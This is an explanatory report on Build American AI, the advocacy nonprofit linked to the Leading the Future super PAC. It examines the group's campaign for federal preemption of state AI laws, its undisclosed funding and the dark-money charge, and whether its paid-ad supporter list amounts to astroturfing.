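# Build American AI's advertising campaign and the charge of dark money and astroturfing

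## What Build American AI is and what its $10 million campaign asked for

Build American AI is a US nonprofit that campaigns for a single national policy on artificial intelligence that would override state AI laws. It is the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, a pro-AI super PAC launched in August 2025. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, independently of candidates, but must report its donors. In November 2025 the two organisations announced a $10 million campaign of advertisements and phone calls aimed at Congress.

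Build American AI is a 501(c)(4), a tax-exempt "social welfare" nonprofit that may lobby and do some election work and generally need not name its donors publicly. Critics therefore call its funding dark money, meaning political spending whose original donors are undisclosed. They also accuse it of astroturfing, which is making a sponsored campaign look like independent support from ordinary citizens. The group mainly runs issue ads, which argue for a policy without asking people to vote for or against a candidate. It wants federal law to override state AI laws, which is known as preemption.

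### Leading the Future and its advocacy arm

Leading the Future opened with more than $100 million in commitments. Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025) reprints the launch announcement, in which the organisers named their supporters: the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. Under their plan, super PACs would spend money supporting candidates who shared the agenda and opposing those who did not. The 501(c)(4) side would produce scorecards on legislation, organise grassroots support, run rapid-response campaigns and lead "proactive policy development".

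Two political strategists run the super PAC. Zac Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a digital consulting firm that has worked for every major Republican national committee. Josh Vlasto was press secretary to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York. Their backgrounds fit the plan, which Fortune (2025) described as support for friendly politicians in both parties. Vlasto also speaks for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network. SiliconANGLE (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Leading the Future hoped to repeat Fairshake's success in defeating sceptics and electing allies.

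Build American AI's executive director, Nathan Leamer, was vice president of public affairs at Targeted Victory and once advised Ajit Pai, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission. Jill Barclay, whom company filings list as the group's legal president, is also a former Targeted Victory executive, Transformer reported in *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*.

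### The launch, and the fight over state laws

The plan for the ads became public in October 2025, when Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* quoted a person familiar with it as saying that Build American AI, a new nonprofit, would spend eight figures on advertising by the spring. Build American AI would run issue ads about legislation in Congress and the states, while Leading the Future would concentrate on the 2026 midterm races.

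The campaign launched on Monday 24 November. CNBC's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* describes a campaign memo, shared by the organisers, that set out television, digital and social media ads and a target of 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices in the first week. Leamer told CNBC that there was already "broad public demand for congressional action".

The week was well chosen, because Republicans in Congress were trying again to block state AI laws. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for a ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation. House Republicans put one into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, their large budget package, but it failed in the Senate. Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen-Backed Super-PAC Pours Millions Into Fighting State AI Regulations* attributed the failure to a backlash in both parties, and noted that several Republicans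 support child safety laws on AI that a complete moratorium could endanger. By 19 November, according to Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, Republicans were circulating new language to block enforcement of state AI laws. CNBC's sources expected them to attach it to a spending bill that Congress could hardly vote down, so that it might pass even if it lacked the support to pass alone. Gizmodo named the annual defence bill as a candidate.

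The White House was preparing a second route. A draft executive order, which leaked the week before the launch, would have set up an "AI Litigation Task Force" to sue states whose AI laws the administration believed conflicted with federal law on matters such as free speech and interstate commerce. It also threatened states with the loss of federal funding. On 18 November President Trump posted that the country needed "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork". The same day, Leamer posted a photograph of himself at the White House, where he said he was discussing a national framework. The president already supported a federal standard, but Congress lacked the votes to pass one, so the campaign directed its phone calls there.

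Alex Bores, a New York state legislator then running for Congress, criticised the campaign on the day it launched. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, a state bill to require safety protocols at the largest AI companies, and Leading the Future had already picked him as its first target. He told CNBC that he strongly agreed the country should eventually have a federal standard, but he objected that the current proposal was to "stop the states from making any progress" before the federal government had solved the problem. Brad Carson heads Public First Action, the rival 501(c)(4) that favours AI safety rules and whose main disclosed donor is the AI company Anthropic. He also accepts the principle, saying in CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) that preemption would be natural if Washington produced a comprehensive federal approach.

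The two sides disagree mostly about what federal rules should contain and whether to block state laws before those rules exist. The industry has a real argument on timing, since companies must comply with whatever the states pass while Congress deliberates. But events have favored Bores's position on timing. Had the moratorium passed in late 2025, the states would have been unable to enforce their laws for the following year, and Congress would have put nothing in their place.

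*AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026) notes that Build American AI applauded an order Trump signed in December 2025. According to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, the order called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework, warned about the costs of a patchwork of state laws, and instructed White House officials to prepare recommendations for legislation. Congress still had to enact the national standard.

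### What the ads asked for

Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* gives the fullest account of the early ads. One carried the line "Congress must act now", and another urged viewers to "support President Trump’s call for a national standard". Others asked people to give their contact details to help the American industry "beat China" and keep jobs at home, and several opposed "state-by-state AI rules".

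Preemption involves two requests, a federal rule and the removal of state rules. The first two slogans mention only the federal rule. Someone who wants strict controls on AI companies could readily agree that "Congress must act now," and so could someone who wants almost none. "Beat China" gives a reason to hurry but doesn't indicate what Congress should pass. The group was much franker in its ads about state-by-state rules, which would have given readers a fair idea of what it wanted.

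Transformer's main finding was that, up to March 2026, Build American AI and its affiliates had never given concrete details of the national standard they wanted, though they had supported efforts to overturn state laws. Apart from the privacy policy, the only mention of regulation Transformer could find on the group's website was in a template letter to legislators, which included the line "let’s clear away unnecessary regulations". The organisations that Build American AI opposes mostly want tougher federal rules, so a person who signed up hoping for a strong federal law could easily have joined a group working against those seeking one.

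It would be unfair to expect statutory text in a Facebook ad, but a website has more room, and the organisers had promised policy development from the start. Build American AI sent candidates a questionnaire on AI policy, but this collected the candidates' positions, not the group's own.

In the summer of 2026, the group ran ads asking people to sign a letter to Congress for a "comprehensive national AI plan". *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* (Ecarma, 2026) draws on Meta's ad library to describe the plan's terms, which include money for the power grid and chip manufacturing, and "a unified approach" to adopting AI. These terms are more specific about electricity than about regulation. They leave open what an AI developer would have to test or report, and who would enforce those requirements.

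Vlasto gave better evidence in July 2026, when he told CNBC that Leading the Future wanted a "broad, national, consistent framework" and denied that it opposed state laws as such. He cited the RAISE Act as an example. Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul got legislators to soften its reporting requirements and cut its penalties, which brought it closer to California's law. Leading the Future supported the final version. It also spent about $8 million against Bores, largely because he had pushed for a stronger one, and he lost his primary. The super PAC's behaviour suggests that the network might accept transparency duties roughly at California's level, with modest penalties, if they were the same in every state, but this is only a guess. Build American AI's ads never proposed such a standard to the public.

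Officials have written more detailed texts, including the White House's *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, released on 20 March 2026. Its recommendations to Congress include grants and tax incentives to help small businesses adopt AI, and enough technical staff in the national security agencies to understand the most advanced models. People who signed in response to the ads before March were backing a standard that nobody had yet written down, though a campaign can reasonably leave drafting to the government.

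### How much of the $10 million is visible

The $10 million, like the eight-figure sum in October, is an announced figure, and outsiders can verify much less spending. Google and Meta publish databases of the political ads they carry, with estimated costs. Transformer used these to estimate that the group's sign-up ads had cost between $500,000 and $600,000 by the beginning of March 2026 and received 10 million to 12 million views.

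That is 5 or 6 per cent of the announced sum, but the figure covers only one type of ad on two companies' platforms. It leaves out television, the phone calls and any online ads that did not collect names. The ad data therefore give only a minimum, and the group may well have spent the full $10 million.

### The data center campaign

On 31 August 2026 Build American AI announced a second large campaign, this one to defend data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. According to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*, the campaign would begin in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, pay for ads, research and local organising, and expand as state legislatures drew up bills for 2027. The group also said it was starting its own super PAC, Building the Future, to back state and federal candidates. It reported about $50 million in what Axios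 described as cash on hand, though some coverage has treated that as the campaign's budget. Axios put the planned spending only at "millions of dollars".

Data centers were already a political issue in all three states. Moore reports that a possible moratorium on construction came up in both parties' primaries for governor of Kansas, and that candidates were also contending with data centers in Ohio's Senate race and Wisconsin's race for governor. OpenAI, whose president is one of Leading the Future's backers, plans a large site in central Ohio and a $15 billion one in Port Washington, Wisconsin. Polls showed that three-quarters of Americans opposed having a data center near their homes. Build American AI and the Data Center Coalition, a trade association, both responded to this opposition. The coalition had been setting up state advocacy groups since 2024, and Moore counted nearly 54 million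 YouTube views for the groups' ads in five states.

Build American AI held up Colorado, Georgia and Texas as models for data center policy. It praised Texas governor Greg Abbott for wanting data centers to pay for the infrastructure they use, although Abbott had also paused new grid approvals pending an audit. Recommending three different states as models seems to conflict with an ad the group ran that same month, in which it said, "When AI rules vary from state to state, innovation grinds to a halt." The two positions can be reconciled because states traditionally handle taxes and power connections for buildings, while the preemption campaign was about laws on AI itself, though the slogan doesn't make that distinction.

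Some of the group's factual claims are weaker than its policy. It wrote that the jobs of workers who build AI infrastructure "are not temporary." Ecarma, a hostile critic, cites Brookings Institution research to argue that most direct data center jobs are temporary construction work and that even large sites usually need fewer than 200 permanent staff. The group also blamed "China-aligned networks" for helping to stall $23.6 billion of projects, relying on a report that Ecarma calls dubious.

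### Where preemption stands in December 2026

Congress has not passed a law overriding state AI laws, though Republicans have tried several times. In May 2026, Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026) reported that Leading the Future and Build American AI were looking for allies in the next Congress to pass a national framework.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft Great American AI Act, the nearest thing to what Build American AI requested in its ads. The draft would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan promised "real accountability for the most powerful frontier systems" in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, published by Obernolte's office. Demand Progress, an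 advocacy group, and more than 130 other organisations asked congressional leaders to reject the draft, arguing that it would end state enforcement.

There was disagreement over how much state law the draft would override. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would leave some state laws alone, including a new Illinois measure on transparency in the largest models. In the same article, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the large technology companies, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". States can go further than a federal floor but not a federal ceiling. Both parties can accept some kind of federal standard, so it matters a great deal which of the two Congress chooses. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told CNBC in July that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything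 we do". Ted Lieu, who co-chairs the House Democrats' AI commission, saw disapproval in both parties of "preempting with nothing", but pointed out that many Democrats had just backed a children's online safety bill with a federal floor.

Since then, proposals have moved towards a federal floor, which would leave stronger state laws in place. On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a national framework for the most advanced AI that they had developed as part of the same package (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). By early December Trahan had revised it, and Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the new version would not override stronger state laws. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI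 Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change, though the new Congress could still pass a federal standard.

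## Who paid, and how much the public can trace

The best public evidence of who funded Build American AI is a federal filing in which Leading the Future reported giving the nonprofit $500,000 on 9 October 2025, about six weeks before the ad campaign began. That is 5 per cent of the campaign's announced $10 million. By the end of August 2026 Build American AI had about $50 million in cash. The public can trace only a small part of it, because Build American AI is a 501(c)(4) and, unlike a super PAC such as Leading the Future, generally does not have to name its donors.

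### From a donor to a super PAC's ad

Super PACs report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that oversees money in federal elections. They must list whom they pay and everyone who gives them more than $200 in a year, with each donor's address, employer and occupation. They typically file every quarter in an election year, with extra reports around the vote, but can file twice in other years. Leading the Future registered in August 2025, so its first report came on 30 January 2026. Anyone who saw the ads in November had to wait two months to learn even about the $500,000.

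Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for the last months of 2025 lists $50.1 million from four contributors: $25 million from an Andreessen Horowitz company, $12.5 million each from Greg and Anna Brockman, and $100,000 from a company called Perplex AI. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for the first quarter shows another $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz in February, bringing the total to $75.1 million. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of an online tracker of political money, had the same total in December, so the super PAC seems to have found no significant new donor since February.

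Some published totals are too high. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, cited FEC filings to put the network's funding at $125 million, but that total counts $50 million twice. The super PAC attributed each of the firm's two gifts equally to the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, so the same money appears under both the firm's name and theirs. Campaign Legal Center (2026), a campaign finance watchdog, made the same mistake in a complaint to the FEC, listing $25 million from each founder as well as $50 million from their firm.

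Perplexity is a government contractor, and the law bars contractors from spending on federal elections. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* noted that the Perplex AI gift came through a technically separate entity.

Leading the Future passes on most of its money. By the end of June 2026 it had sent $20 million to Think Big, a super PAC that backs Democrats, and $20 million to American Mission, which backs Republicans. Someone who sees a Think Big ad can, with some effort, trace the money through Leading the Future to the Brockmans and Andreessen Horowitz.

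The spending is harder to trace. On 5 May 2026 Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint against Think Big and American Mission, accusing them of hiding whom they really pay. Think Big had paid 96.8 per cent of the $6.7 million it spent to Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission had paid about 94 per cent of its $4.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group. Both vendors registered in Delaware on the same day in October 2025, used mail centers in Nevada as their addresses and had no website. American Mission reported paying Summit Ridge for television ads, text messages, consulting, website services and bank fees, a strange range for a firm with no public presence. The only other Summit Ridge client that Campaign Legal Center could find was American Mission Florida, a state committee that Leading the Future also funds.

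A super PAC may hire a genuine firm that subcontracts the work, so the case depends on whether these two are genuine firms. Campaign Legal Center argues that they are extensions of the super PACs. If so, the super PACs would have to name the vendors who made and placed the ads. The circumstantial evidence is fairly strong, but the claim remains an allegation. It concerns whom the super PACs paid, not who funded them. Campaign Legal Center called Build American AI a dark money group in passing but made no legal claim against it.

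Leading the Future does the same thing on a smaller scale. Tech Oversight (2026) objected that the super PAC hides who its consultants are by paying them through a company called Prusik Partners. Those payments came to about $665,000 by the end of March, three-quarters of the super PAC's running costs.

### From a donor to an issue ad

Money given directly to Build American AI is much harder to trace. The FEC's rules cover election spending, and an ad telling viewers that "Congress must act now" isn't election spending. The main exception is for television and radio ads that name a federal candidate shortly before an election. The public can trace even less of the spending online. FEC rules don't cover payments to social media influencers, as Petry (2026) points out in *Money in Politics Roundup*, a brief for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The consumer protection rules that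 require influencers to disclose commercial sponsors don't cover political sponsors either.

A 501(c)(4) has to publish an annual tax return, Form 990. It gives the group's total income and spending, its best-paid contractors and the size of the larger donations it received, but the public version leaves out the donors' names. Since 2020 these groups haven't had to give the names to the tax authorities either. A group that keeps calendar-year accounts has until the following May to file and can get six more months, so Build American AI's return for 2026 may not appear until November 2027. It could show whether the $50 million came from a few large donations or many smaller ones.

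Donors' names can still become public in other ways. A super PAC must report the gifts it makes, which is how the $500,000 was disclosed, and a company can announce what it gave, as Anthropic did with Public First Action.

### How much of the $50 million has a known source

Leading the Future reports all its spending, so it can't have given Build American AI more than the total in its filings. Koltai found that Leading the Future had disbursed about $52 million by early November 2026, and the two filings above give some of the detail.

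| Leading the Future's spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total by early November 2026 | about $52 million |
| Less: Think Big and American Mission | $40 million |
| Less: American Mission Florida | $3 million |
| Less: running costs to 31 March 2026 | $0.9 million |
| Remainder, including the $500,000 to Build American AI | about $8 million |

So at most about $8 million could have reached the nonprofit from the super PAC, and at least $42 million of the $50 million must have come from elsewhere.

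The true gap is probably wider. Running costs after March also have to come out of the $8 million. According to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, Leading the Future started the second quarter with $51.1 million, sent $20 million to its two affiliates and ended with $31.5 million, which left no room for a large gift to Build American AI in those months. Any money it sent after August can't have been part of the $50 million, because the nonprofit already had that sum by then. The $50 million was also cash in the bank, so it excludes whatever the nonprofit had already spent. If the nonprofit really spent $10 million on its first campaign, it had raised about $60 million.

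In April, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reported Leading the Future's announcement that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. By the end of March, its super PACs had reported about $76 million from outside donors, including $500,000 from Ron Conway to Think Big and $250,000 from a Joe Lonsdale company to American Mission. That leaves at least $64 million outside the federal filings. Some of it may have been pledges, which political groups often announce as if they were cash, but the rest most likely went to Build American AI.

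The filing lists $500,000 from Leading the Future to Build American AI. NOTUS wrote that Leading the Future gave "$5 million each" to its two super PACs and Build American AI, which could be read as saying that the nonprofit also got $5 million.

None of this identifies the unnamed donors. They may well be the same people who fund the super PAC, giving again anonymously. They may include companies that would rather not appear on an FEC list.

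### Is OpenAI one of the funders?

Build American AI's own executive director, Nathan Leamer, named OpenAI as a funder. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* published text messages in which he told its reporter on 3 May 2026 that "four separate entities" funded him for the project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". Asked later how the network's leaders divided their work, he replied that "the corporate funders all have a say" but deal directly with Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto.

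Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, denied to Transformer that the super PAC or any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI, and said that Moffatt and Vlasto alone make the decisions. OpenAI's spokesperson said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it. In a 1 June statement quoted in the newsletter Obsolete, OpenAI wrote that the Brockmans' engagement with Leading the Future was "in a personal capacity, not on behalf of the company".

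The filings, though limited, are consistent with OpenAI's denial, since they don't list the company among Leading the Future's contributors. Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for its president. Citation Needed groups the network's named donors under four related companies, two of them AI companies, which would match Leamer's count of four. This explanation is a guess, but it seems likelier than the group's director casually telling a journalist about a secret corporate donation.

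The denial about the Brockmans is true only of direct donations to Build American AI. Leading the Future sent the group $500,000 in October 2025. By then, Leading the Future had raised $50.1 million, about half of it from the Brockmans, who had given $25 million a few weeks earlier.

It is also hard to separate the personal politics of Brockman, OpenAI's president, from the company's. He told WIRED in February that his political donations served OpenAI's mission, according to Obsolete. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, advised on setting up both Leading the Future and Build American AI, but says he has no current role. Obsolete also quotes Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, as saying that congressional offices routinely describe Leading the Future's wishes as OpenAI's. More generally, New York Times reporter Teddy Schleifer said that a personal donation lets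 a company "have it both ways" because it can disown the gift or take credit for it.

Transformer found that Build American AI endorsed an Illinois AI safety bill, SB 315, shortly after OpenAI did. The timing is weak evidence that OpenAI controls the group, because the bill had already passed and a lobby group has good reasons to accept a law it can't stop. Leading the Future has also often sided with Andreessen Horowitz, which takes a harder line on state laws than OpenAI does.

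There is decent evidence that people at OpenAI helped create the network and could influence it, but very little that the company itself paid for it. Critics often fail to distinguish between the two. Petry, for example, calls Think Big "a super PAC funded by OpenAI", although its money came from the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and Conway.

### The argument over disclosure

Petry's case for disclosure is based on *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that freed corporations to spend on elections. The Court also held, eight to one, that the government can make political spenders name their donors, so that voters can "give proper weight to different speakers and messages". By Petry's count, groups that hide their donors spent at least $1.9 billion on federal races in 2024, nearly double the 2020 record.

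The Court was writing about elections, but its reasoning also applies to ads about legislation. A viewer who looks up Build American AI will quickly learn that the AI industry is behind it, but not which companies and investors paid, or how much. That matters because these companies also lobby in their own names. If a company publicly endorsed a safety bill while funding ads against similar bills, legislators would want to know.

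Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) calls for stronger transparency rules, but presents them as a partial fix and an end to unlimited election spending as the better solution. Petry supports two bills, the Disclose Act and the Honest Ads Act, which would require groups that spend on federal campaigns to name their major donors. Under the bills as Petry describes them, a group that ran only issue ads about Congress might still be able to keep its donors private.

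The simplest defence of Build American AI is that its structure is lawful and common. Even Transformer, which has published much of the critical reporting on the group, wrote that issue advocacy "arguably does not have a vital need for funding transparency". The Supreme Court has also protected the privacy of members and donors. In 1958 it stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, to hand over its membership list, because members whose names became public had lost jobs and faced violence. In 2021 it struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state. But the case for privacy is much weaker for investors who have already put $25 million each into the same cause under their own names than for people whom exposure would put in danger.

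Leading the Future can also reply that it names its own donors, which is true. That disclosure has some value because the super PAC and its affiliates are the part of the network that spends money to elect and defeat candidates, but it doesn't show where Build American AI's $50 million came from.

### The same test applied to Public First Action

Public First Action is also a 501(c)(4), but it funds three super PACs: Public First, which works with both parties; Jobs and Democracy, for Democrats; and Defending Our Values, for Republicans. It had given them $24.3 million by early November, according to Koltai. The spending figures in this table come from Citation Needed's *Networks*, and the rest come from Axios, Koltai and the filings.

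| Measure | Leading the Future network | Public First network |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit's stated cash | about $50 million (August 2026) | more than $50 million (April 2026) |
| Nonprofit money with a named source | $500,000, and at most about $8 million | $40 million, from Anthropic |
| Nonprofit's reported gifts to super PACs | none | $24.3 million |
| Named donors to the super PACs | Andreessen Horowitz, $50 million; the Brockmans, $25 million | Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, $1 million, and others |
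| Super PACs' spending on candidates by July 2026 | $24.7 million | $20.8 million |

Public First Action's largest donor is public, while Build American AI's are not, but the Public First network's election money is much harder to trace than its rival's. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave Public First Action millions on condition that the group not use them on elections. If Public First Action kept to that, the $24.3 million it passed to super PACs came entirely from other donors, whom it hasn't named. Transformer made the same calculation earlier in 2026, when the figure was $5.5 million. Anthropic's restriction also limits the group less than it seems to, because the group can pay its other bills with Anthropic's money and save other donors' money for campaigns.

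Axios reported that Public First Action gave the super PAC Jobs and Democracy nearly $10 million in the second quarter. At the time, the super PAC was spending heavily to help Alex Bores in his New York primary. Voters there had a harder time finding out who funded the defence of Bores than who funded the attacks on him.

Public First Action declined to discuss its donors with Transformer. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher who openly gave $500,000 to one of its super PACs, said that using a nonprofit in this way "seems pretty standard". It is, and Build American AI does the same, but the practice fits poorly with Public First Action's choice of "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. Campaign Legal Center defines dark money groups as those that spend on elections without disclosing their sources. Under that narrower definition, the label fits Public First Action better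 than it fits Build American AI, which runs issue ads about preemption.

### Building the Future

That difference may not last. Building the Future, the super PAC that Build American AI announced in August, began running ads in mid-October, according to Citation Needed. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that by 1 December the super PAC had spent $2.51 million, all supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina. The tracker's income data runs only to 30 September, and the super PAC had reported no income by then.

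Citation Needed believes that Building the Future has the same main backers as the rest of the network. That is plausible, but neither tracker lists a donor. The super PAC will eventually have to name its contributors. If Andreessen Horowitz or the Brockmans gave the money directly, the public will be able to trace it to them. If Build American AI gave it, the filing will list only that nonprofit, and Leading the Future's network will have begun funding a super PAC with a nonprofit's money, as Public First Action does.

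## How the list of supporters was built, and whether it is grassroots support

In February 2026 Build American AI announced that it had signed up more than 500,000 "grassroots advocates". Most of them are probably real people, but the group seems to have found them mainly through paid ads, and it has published very little about what they have done since. So "mailing list" would be a safer description than "grassroots".

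### From an ad to a letter

People who respond to one of the group's sign-up ads enter their contact details on a web page, and the group adds them to its list. It can then ask them to call Congress or to send legislators a letter it has already drafted. Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* reported that, by the group's own account, supporters were calling congressional offices, signing petitions and sending letters, but not donating money. The group presents the size of the list to Congress and the press as a sign of public support.

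Build American AI told Axios that it wanted a million "activists" by Memorial Day, in late May. By March, Leading the Future's leaders had told the news outlet Punchbowl that the total was close to a million, according to Transformer. Build American AI doesn't appear to have published a count since. When it announced its data center campaign in August, Axios reported plans for more "grassroots engagement" but no new total.

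The labels "supporters", "grassroots advocates" and "activists" are somewhat suspect because they all refer here to the same people, and the only thing those people are all known to have done is fill in a form.

### What a name cost

The group told Axios that it built the list through "online petitions and digital outreach". Transformer concluded that the main source of names appeared to be the sign-up ads. It estimated that by the beginning of March these ads had cost $500,000 to $600,000 and received 10 million to 12 million views.

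If ads produced the whole list, the cost per name is the total spending divided by the number of names, and the sign-up rate is the number of names divided by the number of views.

| If ads produced every name | List of 500,000 | List of 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per name | $1.00 to $1.20 | $0.50 to $0.60 |
| Sign-ups as a share of views | 4.2 to 5 per cent | 8.3 to 10 per cent |

These figures are rough, partly because the group announced its 500,000 names a little before the ad data ends. They also leave out staff, consultants and television.

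The sign-up rates look too high. Social media ads usually get clicks on fewer than one view in twenty, and not everyone who clicks completes the form. The same person may also see an ad several times, so the share of people who signed up would have to be even higher than the rate per view. Some of the names therefore probably came from elsewhere, perhaps from petitions that people shared or from allied groups' lists, though this is a guess. If ads produced only half of the 500,000 names, each of those names cost $2.00 to $2.40 and the sign-up rate was a more ordinary 2.1 to 2.5 per cent.

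Either way, Build American AI spent little per name, and the amount doesn't show how strongly supporters feel. Someone who gave an email address to "beat China" may care deeply about AI policy or may have soon forgotten the ad. Better evidence would be the number of people who called more than once, wrote a letter in their own words or went to a meeting. Build American AI presumably has some of these figures and would have good reason to publish them if they were impressive.

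CNBC reported a first-week target of 10,000 calls, the only specific figure for action. That would be one call for every 50 names on the later list.

Brad Carson, who runs the rival organisation Public First Action and has an interest in discrediting the list, called it "vaporware", a word for software that a company announces but never delivers. There is no evidence that the names are made up, and Transformer thought the list appeared to contain "plenty of real people". But the charge is reasonable if the promised product was an organised body of voters who will act on AI policy, because Transformer found it difficult to say how many of those people, "if any", were strongly committed to the group's mission.

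### The crypto precedent

The cryptocurrency industry had already found that a list of uncommitted people can still be worth half a million dollars. The exchange Coinbase created a 501(c)(4) called Stand With Crypto, which gave candidates letter grades and set up local chapters of "crypto advocates" to write to and call Congress. Its supporters also made at least four lobbying visits to the Capitol. Coinbase was also one of the largest donors to Fairshake, the crypto super PAC. Stand With Crypto and Fairshake had no formal connection but often worked towards the same ends.

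The crypto and AI campaigns overlap in people as well as methods. Transformer noted that Chris Lehane, now at OpenAI, is often credited with designing the crypto strategy. In an article on Targeted Victory, the consulting firm where Build American AI's director used to work, Transformer reported that a vice president of the firm ran Stand With Crypto.

According to Transformer, few of Stand With Crypto's advocates became effective organisers, but the group did a great deal to make the industry look as if it had public support. When critics saw a few executives with niche demands, the industry could point to ordinary people who wanted light regulation. Politicians who dismissed the campaign risked seeming to dismiss their own constituents, and reporters who found little evidence of a "crypto voter" had to add that Stand With Crypto had numbers to the contrary. Some of the numbers were hard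 to believe. Axios wrote that the industry said it had mobilised 52 million people in 2023, or about one American adult in five.

Congress passed a major bill on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency, after the 2024 elections. But Fairshake had spent about $200 million on those elections, by CNBC's count, and nobody can separate the effect of that money from the effect of the list of crypto supporters. Crypto owners also had savings at stake in the rules. A person who signs up to help America "beat China" usually has no such direct interest, so Build American AI may find its supporters harder to mobilise.

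### Is the list astroturf?

Researchers don't agree on what astroturfing is. *Inauthentic Authenticity* (Alloing, Fournier and colleagues, 2026), a review of the academic literature, traces the word to Lloyd Bentsen, a Democratic senator from Texas who received a pile of letters in 1985 opposing his plan to raise alcohol taxes. Bentsen said he could tell grass roots from Astroturf, a brand of synthetic grass, and called the letters "generated mail". It isn't clear whether the alcohol lobby wrote them itself, paid others to write them, or drafted letters that real citizens then signed. Build American AI does something very close to the last of these with its template letter.

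Alloing and colleagues separate the question of whether the citizens are authentic from the question of whether the sponsor is open about its role. Critics often treat these as one question. Other scholars look at who starts and pays for a campaign, what the participants understand, and whether they act on their own initiative.

Build American AI started the list and paid for the ads, with money that came at least partly from the AI industry through Leading the Future. This alone is weak evidence of astroturfing, because paid recruitment is common in American politics. The sociologist Edward Walker studied the consulting firms that do this work and found that nearly 40 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, appeared on the client list of at least one of them. According to the summary of Walker's *Grassroots for Hire*, elite consultants are behind much of today's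 mass participation, and some advocacy groups hire them too. If sponsorship alone made a campaign astroturf, the term would apply to much of ordinary advocacy.

A better test is whether the campaign hid its sponsor. *Serf and Turf* (2011), a study of paid online crowds, defines astroturfing as campaigns that an organisation sponsors but disguises as spontaneous, decentralised movements. By this standard the sign-up ads do fairly well, because Google and Meta's records link them to Build American AI, which is how Transformer could add up their cost. The announcement of the list does worse, because "digital outreach" is an evasive description of half a million dollars of advertising. Neither Build American AI nor Leading the Future addressed Transformer's questions about the campaign. Even people who knew that Build American AI was asking for their email address couldn't find out who most of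 its donors were.

The list is clearly not astroturfing if the term requires impostors. *QAnon Propaganda on Twitter as Information Warfare* (2022) defines it this way, as a centrally coordinated disinformation campaign whose participants pretend to be ordinary citizens acting independently. Nobody has produced evidence that the list is full of invented people or paid actors.

It is much less certain whether the real people on the list knew what they were joining, because only some of the ads named state AI rules as the target. No published data show how many names came from each kind of ad, so informed supporters could make up most of the list or a small part of it.

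The usefulness of a list of supporters to a campaign doesn't depend much on how informed those supporters are. Walker (2014), in *The Industry Behind Turbotax's Astroturfing*, described how consultants for Intuit, which sells tax software, recruited NAACP officials and religious leaders to oppose a plan that would have spared many Americans from filing tax returns. Policymakers discount lobbying by a company's own managers and shareholders as self-interest, but pay more attention to people with no obvious stake. Half a million ordinary citizens could help AI companies get that attention. Walker also found that the most deceptive campaigns often backfire when journalists or advocacy groups expose them, which gives Build American AI a practical reason to be more open about its ads.

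*Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* proposes a way to check whether supporters on social media act unprompted. Participants in an astroturfing campaign follow central instructions, so their messages are more alike in timing and wording than those of a grassroots movement, whose members respond to cues from their peers. Congressional offices could check their mail in a similar way, by looking at whether letters about AI arrive in bursts and in identical words. The template letter suggests that many would. But civil rights groups, gun owners' groups and environmental charities also send their members form letters, so a positive result would show that the letters were centrally organised but not that they were deceptive.

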